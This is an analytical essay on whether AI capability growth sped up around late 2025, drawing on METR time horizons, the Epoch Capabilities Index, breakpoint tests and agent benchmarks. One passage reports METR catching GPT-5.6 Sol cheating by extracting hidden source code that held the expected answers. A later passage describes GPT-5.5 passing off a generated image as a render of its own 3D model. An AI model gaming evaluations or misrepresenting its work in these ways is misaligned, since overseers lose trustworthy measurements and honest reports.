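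The 80 per cent horizon had been growing more slowly until then. On the original tasks, it was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4 and 25 for GPT-5. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, its doubling time was about 220 days, compared with 135 for the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, nearly three times GPT-5's. Growth seems to have sped up, but the Opus 4.6 figure comes from different tasks and includes the March correction, which generally raised 80 per cent horizons.

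The ratio between the two horizons does not support the idea of a sudden gain in reliability. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 18 per cent as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and Opus 4.6's is about 10 per cent as long. By this measure, the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time grew faster than the length of tasks they could complete reliably. The correction narrowed the gap between the horizons, since it raised the 80 per cent figures and lowered the 50 per cent figures for recent models.

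The ratio is sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as though it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Those few failures had flattened the curve fitted to the model's results. Without them the curve was steeper, so it crossed 80 per cent at a longer task length and 50 per cent at a shorter one.

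METR also tried giving every model the same slope, and this version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any other it tested. A common slope makes the 80 per cent horizon a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. A private reanalysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, finds that both double every 121 days even under METR's usual method. The two series show much the same trend over several years, and the data can't reliably tell them apart over a few months.

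### Task length and difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Their two versions of the curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line by all 12 of their scoring rules, although much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the comparison between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hardly changes.

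Nguyen and Fithian also show that METR learns little from repeating a task. If repeated runs of a task were independent, the model would pass every time or fail every time in about 60 per cent of the sets of runs, but it does so in 83 per cent. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of eight tasks. Because there are few long tasks, the estimates for them are even less certain than one would expect from the number of runs.

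Because a model's runs at the same task tend to all succeed or all fail, a new model can often reliably complete a task that the previous one couldn't do at all. For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run at one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. This pattern fits the threshold explanation of what people reported that winter.

The flat region might also have exaggerated the speed-up of 2024, because a small gain in ability could carry a model across it and multiply its time horizon by up to 15. The frontier rose from a horizon of 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so it crossed most of the region when growth was fastest.

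But METR's published figures probably don't contain much of this exaggeration. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost coincide with METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). If the flat region had stretched METR's figures for 2024, the two series should diverge in that year. METR's straight line seems to average over the region because it uses every model's results on tasks of all lengths. The flat region would then explain little of the speed-up in METR's series, though it would exaggerate growth in the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian calculate with their own curve. This is an inference from their results that they don't draw themselves. Lewis's objection also still applies, because an ability scale has no natural unit either.

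### The ceiling of the task set

By February 2026 METR (2026) considered even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 17 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, few results lie beyond its 50 per cent point, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent.

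METR also had to estimate the lengths of most of the longest tasks. It has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimates, because a task is more likely to be in that group if its length was overestimated. METR's rough adjustment for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent but does not substantially change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Correcting the error would therefore make growth since the supposed break in November look slower.

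Cheating then made the measurement still less certain. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
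|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, under the usual rule, but more than 20 times ahead under the most lenient one. The interval for the middle value extends to over five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

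METR published its next measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful.

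Agents do worse on even routine research work inside an AI company than their results on METR's older tasks suggest. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 implies that the model succeeds at about 70 per cent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents using newer models completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

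## Combined benchmark scores and statistical tests for a break

METR's tasks are mostly software work, and few are still long enough to challenge the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and other fields. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale has no maximum, and Epoch keeps adding benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. The index covers nearly every major model since 2023, which is enough data to test statistically whether and when the pace of progress changed.

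### How overlapping benchmarks become one scale

Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on an easy test and 20 per cent on a medium one, while model B scores 80 per cent on the medium test and 20 per cent on a hard one. The models have only the medium test in common, but that is enough to put both models and all three tests in order. Item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, turns such overlaps into numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

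expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If all three tests in the example have a slope of 1, model A is 1.4 units above the easy test and 1.4 below the medium one, and model B is 1.4 above the medium test and 1.4 below the hard one. The hard test is therefore about 5.5 units harder than the easy one, although no model took both.

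A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models of similar ability. ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code) have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. To raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

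Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It does not use release dates or computing power, so a straight-line rise in capability over time would not be built into the method. Epoch AI includes a model if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

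Any new result can shift the scores of old models. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 at 152.0, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. In data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, at 153.3 against 153.1. The index also normally leaves out models from before 2023, so it can't be used to test Amodei's claim about a whole decade. A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, objected that leaving out these models also makes it hard to know how well the method will cope once today's benchmarks are saturated too.

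Epoch AI treats the index as linear but adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so equal gains on the index multiplied task length by the same factor. The same gain also raises some benchmark scores more than others. Going from 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, 10 on WeirdML, and hardly any on a test that is far too easy or too hard.

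Lewis's objection that the data do not determine the units also has some support from the method's developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that a straight line stopping at 0 and 100 per cent fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped formula (R² of 0.868, against 0.864).

### A bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. The speed-up was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold change they had required to count it as an acceleration.

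Epoch AI then repeated the analysis with an extended version of the index, covering 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Seventeen of them set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they join, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

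A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to charge for the added flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of adjustable numbers in the fit, and L is how probable the data are under the fitted line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. The bent line has two more, the second slope and the date of the bend. With 17 points, each additional number adds a penalty of ln 17, or about 2.8, to the Bayesian information criterion, where lower values are better.

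The bend improved the fit by about 9.2 and added a penalty of about 5.7, so the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. If the two lines were equally plausible beforehand, the bent one is now nearly six times as likely as the straight one. This is moderate support, and probably a little overstated, because choosing the best of 5,000 dates for the bend gives more chances to fit noise than the formula allows for. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points at random 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80 per cent of the samples.

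The date of the bend is less certain than its existence, with a 90 per cent interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. An amateur statistician did a similar analysis of METR's time horizons, refitting them thousands of times with a random fifth of the frontier models removed each time. The bent line again had a lower BIC than the straight line. Half of the resulting breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95 per cent fell before mid-May.

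Almost all of these dates are earlier than 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. But the estimated date of a bend depends on the kind of line the analyst allows, so the dates may not rule out the most popular explanation for the speed-up, which is that reasoning models caused it.

### Two lines instead of one bent line

If two segments have to meet, the fitted line can change slope but cannot jump. If reasoning models started well above the older trend and also improved faster, then to reach their scores, the best continuous line would have to steepen before they were released.

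In its analysis of the September 2026 data, Epoch AI drops the requirement and fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6, so the level jumped by about nine months of progress at the old rate, in addition to the change in slope. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it meets the other in early February 2024. A method that forbids jumps could therefore date the change seven months too early, so a breakpoint in spring 2024 is compatible with a cause that arrived in September 2024.

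Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this pattern against several others by comparing eight curves. One is a single straight line, one is a line that can bend once, and one uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five steepen continuously, ranging from a nearly straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

The researchers fitted all eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. They judged each curve by how well it predicted results for models that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the following six months. They then added one observation at a time, repeating the process until they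 reached the end of the data. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, needs no separate penalty for flexibility, because a curve that fits noise in the old data will usually predict the new data badly.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher on all three and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show whether it sped up once, in 2024, or has kept speeding up since. In the second case, progress would have been faster at the end of 2025 than a year earlier without anything special happening that November.

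On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

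### What changed in 2024

The term "reasoning model" covers several changes that developers made within a few months of each other. They used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power for each answer, and trained them to write out their working. The index can't separate the effects of these changes. The WeirdML results are some reason to favour reinforcement learning as the cause, since a general improvement should have appeared there too.

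Non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024, which the arrival of reasoning models alone doesn't explain. In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scores 126.5 despite being released nearly a year later. Over the following year, the top score among non-reasoning models rose 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Their average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year in which they improved nearly as fast as reasoning models.

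GPT-4 may explain part of the apparent acceleration. It was so far ahead in March 2023 that its rivals took a year to catch up, and that flat year just before the supposed break makes later progress look faster. When Epoch AI included models from before GPT-4, the early rate rose from 6 points a year to 8, because the data then included the large step up to GPT-4 as well as the pause after it. The early scores are also imprecise, with a 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 of 120.8 to 130.1.

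Another possibility is that reinforcement learning on programming tasks began before anyone sold a reasoning model. Some observers suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, because it was unusually good at software work for a model that did not write out long reasoning. It scored 3.5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, which had been released less than four months earlier, so the rate of improvement was about 11 points a year.

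Ho and colleagues found little sign that developers had produced an apparent speed-up by training for the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading companies report and once from benchmarks that none of them report. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on average, or about two months of progress at the recent rate, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

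### The forecast that growth would level off

Ge and colleagues also separate reasoning from the rest of a model's ability, but conclude that progress may soon flatten. Besides the single S-curve described earlier, they propose a model of METR's time horizon with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning part is zero for models that lack it. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the parts are multiplied together, a new technology can keep overall growth looking exponential after an older one has flattened. In the fitted version, base ability grew fastest around 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability is projected to grow fastest around 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then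 falls below it, unless another breakthrough adds a third part.

The reported fit is weak evidence for the single S-curve, even though its mean squared error is only 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential curve. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, where an error of ten minutes hardly matters for a recent model. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the minutes themselves, and they also measured the error of all three curves in minutes. They acknowledge that this is unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it.

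Later models provide a better test of the single S-curve, and their results contradicted it almost immediately. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point in June 2025, when the frontier was between o3's 91 minutes and Grok 4's 110, so the ceiling was a little over 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and measured 289 minutes on the same tasks, but its interval reached down to 109 minutes, so that result alone was not decisive. Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours. METR measured it on an enlarged task set, but scaling the ceiling by the change in GPT-5's horizon between the two sets only raises it to about five hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

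The two-part model is harder to test, because it departs from the exponential curve only after METR's measurements had become unreliable. Until then, both forecasts were too low. Extending METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of just under seven hours at Opus 4.6's release. In the simplified version that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, growth also slows steadily on a logarithmic axis once the first technology has passed its inflection point, but METR's series has become steeper since 2024.

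A plateau is still possible. Ge and colleagues argue that exponential growth has depended on continued breakthroughs, which nobody can guarantee, and a few good models in early 2026 are not enough to refute that.

### Two speeds from one table

The ECI can show either a dramatic acceleration or a slight slowdown at the end of 2025, depending on the models compared. The scores below are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and every model in the table set a record when it came out.

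| From | To | Points gained | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GPT-5 Pro (7 October) | 0.3 | 61 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Pro (7 October) | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December) | 4.8 | 65 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 1.2 | 56 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 6.2 | 182 | 12 |

In the nine weeks from October to December, progress was nearly twice as fast as the usual 14 points a year. Over the six months around those weeks, it was slightly slower than usual. The nine weeks begin with GPT-5 Pro, which was barely better than GPT-5 and so left the next models plenty of room to improve on it, and end just after a cluster of releases.

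Measurement errors also affect growth rates more over short windows. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.2 Pro's score extends about two points in each direction. An error of two points changes the rate measured over nine weeks by 11 points a year, but changes the rate measured over six months by only 4 points a year.

The autumn rise was real. Google and OpenAI released better models in quick succession, but the same frontier had been almost flat for the two months before. Anyone who counts the rise as a break would have to explain why the pause before it doesn't also count.

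### Whether the index changed course in November 2025

Opus 4.5, the model that programmers praised most that winter, did not set a record on the index. It scores 149.97, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which came out in August, and 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, which led in November. These scores gave programmers little reason to be impressed by Opus 4.5, unless they valued something the index doesn't measure.

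The index probably understates models like Opus 4.5, because their strengths are mostly in coding and a single score dilutes them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, than its overall capability predicted. Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses pictures. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis in which a second factor after general ability, named "Claudiness", distinguishes models that are good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

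Even on the ECI, Anthropic's models did improve faster from the autumn of 2025 than they had over the preceding months:

| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 11.8 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 5.1 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 8.1 | 23 |
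| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7.5 | 22 |

This agrees with METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown faster since October 2025. Programmers who mostly used Claude would have seen a speed-up at about the time they reported one. But the speed-up followed an unusually slow seven months, and over the full two years Anthropic's scores rose by an average of 16 to 17 points a year, close to the industry average. Part of the change was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The dates in the table were also chosen to fit the pattern in the scores, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would with dates chosen in advance.

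The frontier as a whole shows at most a modest acceleration. A straight line through the seven record-setting reasoning models before November 2025 rises by about 12.7 points a year, and one through the six from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by about 17.3. With so few models, each rate is uncertain by about ±4 points a year. By the BIC, a single line through all 13 models is very slightly better than two separate lines, even with the break date fixed in advance.

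There was no sudden jump in the level of scores either. The trend line through the earlier models, extended to 18 November 2025, gives 153.1, exactly Gemini 3 Pro's score. The best score then rose above the line, and the gap was about three points in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. But no model in the table beat Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and by mid-August the line had reached 162.4, just below the best score of 162.5. One strong release in September could put the best score several points above the line again. The gap is too small to date a break, because it appears and disappears with individual releases.

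### How large a break the tests could have found

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, in which they knew whether progress had sped up. The method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the cases where there was none, and in more than half of them under some conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation. An acceleration reported by such a method in January 2026 would have been weak evidence of a real one.

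The published searches for a break were even less suited to finding one in November 2025. Epoch AI tried only break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in its data, which ended in December 2025, so it could not have chosen November whatever the scores were. The comparison of eight curves came out on 16 April 2026 and judged predictions mainly over six months, but at most five months had passed since the supposed break. Epoch AI's analyses are therefore good evidence of a change in 2024, but hardly any evidence against a second one in late 2025.

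Epoch AI's prediction intervals show roughly how large a jump would have had to be to stand out. For a record-setting model released on 27 November 2025, the trend predicts a score of 154.4, with a 90 per cent interval from 151.7 to 158.3. A jump of less than four points, or about three months of normal progress, would therefore have looked like ordinary scatter. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a jump of nearly four points would make the longest tasks an agent can complete about 70 per cent longer, which many users would notice.

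A lasting change of slope becomes easier to detect with time. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year in November, the frontier would have left the interval after about four months and reached roughly 174 by mid-August 2026. It was at 162.5, so the index rules out a lasting doubling in general capability. If the rate had risen by a third, to about 19 points a year, the frontier would still have been inside the interval in August, so the index can't rule out a change of that size.

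It also cannot exclude a larger change that affected only agents. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. These four scores are much better than a single score at predicting benchmark results that were left out of the fit. At the end of August 2026, the frontier on the agentic scale seemed to be accelerating "with the latest releases", which points to mid-2026 more than to November 2025.

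That scale is based on very little data. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to build in the expectation that each new model in a family improves on the last, and improves more when the gap between releases is longer. This tends to smooth out sudden jumps between releases.

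## Scores on single agent benchmarks

The combined index stayed close to its trend in the winter of 2025–26, but scores on single benchmarks changed by very different amounts. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, tripled in a month, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, rose by less than four points. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, agents failed at more than 95 per cent of the work both before and after. If someone followed only one of these tests, their conclusion about whether agents improved suddenly would have depended mostly on which test they followed.

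### Four tests over one winter

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows the model a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid with every cell correct. The puzzles need no tools, so strictly speaking the test measures models rather than agents. GPT-5.1, released on 12 November, scored 17.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November with 31.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Opus 4.5 followed on 24 November with 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 52.9 per cent for the model it released on 11 December.

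*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Another expert compares the model's document with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check software repairs. Its problem reports come from 12 popular Python projects, according to CodeSOTA, a website that compiles scores.

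*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include animation, architecture and audio editing, and took a person 29 hours on average. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

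The later scores in the table come from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *ARC-AGI-2* lists results that companies report for their own models.

| Test | Before the supposed break | November–December 2025 models | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
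| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% (GPT-5.1) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February); 85.0% (GPT-5.5, April) |
| GDPval | 38.8% (GPT-5); 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | still 74% in mid-February |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% (GPT-5.1) | 80.9% (Opus 4.5) | no higher score on CodeSOTA's list |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, October) | about 4% (Opus 4.5) | 4.2% (Opus 4.6, February); 15.8% (Fable 5, July) |

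The size of the jump on GDPval depends on which earlier model is the baseline. OpenAI compared GPT-5.2, which scored 70.9 per cent, with its own GPT-5, a gain of 32 points in four months. But Claude Opus 4.1 had already scored 47.6 per cent, so GPT-5.2 raised the best score by 23 points. About 21 points of GPT-5.2's score come from ties, according to Brand and Burnham, so experts preferred its work to the professional's about half the time.

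Some of the gain may also come from tidier documents. Experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated the squares with better instructions, which included telling the model to look at its pages before submitting them, and the share of comparisons it won rose by five points. A client would notice that improvement, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the work better.

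### Why a test looks abrupt in the middle

To see how benchmark scores rise between 0 and 100 per cent, it helps to convert a score into odds, the number of successes per failure:

odds = score ÷ (100 − score)

Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of success on a test by the same factor, whatever the current score. The odds are the share of the test passed divided by the share failed, so a score of 80 per cent gives odds of 4. Suppose agents improve at a steady rate that quadruples their odds on some test every year. If they start at 2 per cent, they score 8, 25, 57, 84 and 95 per cent over the next five years. These scores follow an S-curve, with 59 of the 93 points gained in the two years when scores rise from 25 to 84 per cent, even though the agents improve at the same rate throughout.

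The same year of progress therefore raises scores by very different amounts on different tests. A score of 33 per cent rises to 67, one of 80 per cent to 94, and one of 2.5 per cent to about 9.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can be used to check how much of the difference between real tests comes from this effect. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Pro contains software repairs harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. The last column is calculated from the scores.

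| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Points gained | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% | 52.9% | 35.3 | 5.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 72.8% | 86.2% | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) | 31.0% | 40.3% | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 80.0% | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.8% | 55.6% | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The S-curve explains only part of the jump on ARC-AGI-2. If the odds of a correct answer had grown by the same factor as on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, the score would have risen from 17.6 to about 33 per cent, but it reached 52.9 per cent. Some of the remaining gap could be because tests differ in how sharply they separate good models from slightly better ones. GPT-5.2 may also have improved more at this kind of puzzle than at anything else in the table.

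GPT-5.1, OpenAI's November model, scored almost exactly 50 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a level at which any improvement should show most clearly. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December model, scored less than five points higher, so a ceiling is not the main reason that scores on SWE-bench Verified hardly rose. The small gains in software repair on both tests fit poorly with the sharp-break reading, which is mostly about coding, though the programmers who changed their minds tended to credit Opus 4.5 more than GPT-5.2.

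The highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified may be below 100 per cent. Faulty grading matters little while agents fail most tasks through their own errors, but near the top of the scale it can account for most of the remaining failures. Researchers at Princeton found this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that correcting the grading raised Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 per cent. It also mentions unreliable tests in SWE-bench Verified, so an agent stuck at 80 per cent there may have less room to improve than it appears.

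### Freelance projects, near the floor and above it

At the bottom of the S-curve, even a large improvement barely changes the score. GPT-5 completed four of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index and GPT-5.2 completed six, even though GPT-5.2 had almost doubled GPT-5's score on GDPval. Someone who relied on the index in early 2026 could reasonably have concluded that agents had barely improved.

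Mazeika and colleagues expected this problem and added a second measure. Evaluators compare two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to acceptable. These choices determine each agent's Elo rating, as results do in chess. In October 2025 the ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Under the Elo formula, evaluators should prefer Manus's attempt to Gemini's about 64 per cent of the time, a clear difference although Gemini had completed two projects and Manus six. Newer models generally had higher ratings, so agents were already improving at freelance work while nearly all their work remained unacceptable.

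By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, or 16.1 according to *Import AI 464* (Clark 2026). Part of that rise came from changes in how the Center for AI Safety ran the agents. Brand and Burnham point out that in the first evaluations, agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. But Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3 per cent with the same tools and critic, so the newer model probably accounts for a good part of the final doubling.

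A different judge could have made the improvement look much larger. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the rate at which human evaluators had accepted projects from a group of earlier models, which was 3.3 per cent. The automated judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. Its results would have implied a fivefold improvement over the earlier models instead of a twofold one. It missed faults that a client would find, such as a picture from an image generator that GPT-5.5 passed off as a render of its own 3D model.

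The index also casts doubt on how widely METR's approach applies. Agents succeed at its long projects about as often as at its short ones, so the data give no meaningful time horizon. Agents still can't do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's finding that longer tasks are harder seems to hold better for software than for work in general.

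### Cyber tasks and a break in spring

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons on computer security tasks in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the best models' 80 per cent time horizon on these tasks. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do but keeps the results comparable over time.

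In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The new figure describes the whole period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. So although the revision came in the same winter as the programmers' change of mind, it is better evidence that the institute had underestimated the earlier pace than that anything changed in November. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks.

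Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and its data can hardly settle the question. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five. With so few failures, the results don't show how much longer a task would have to be before these models began to fail.

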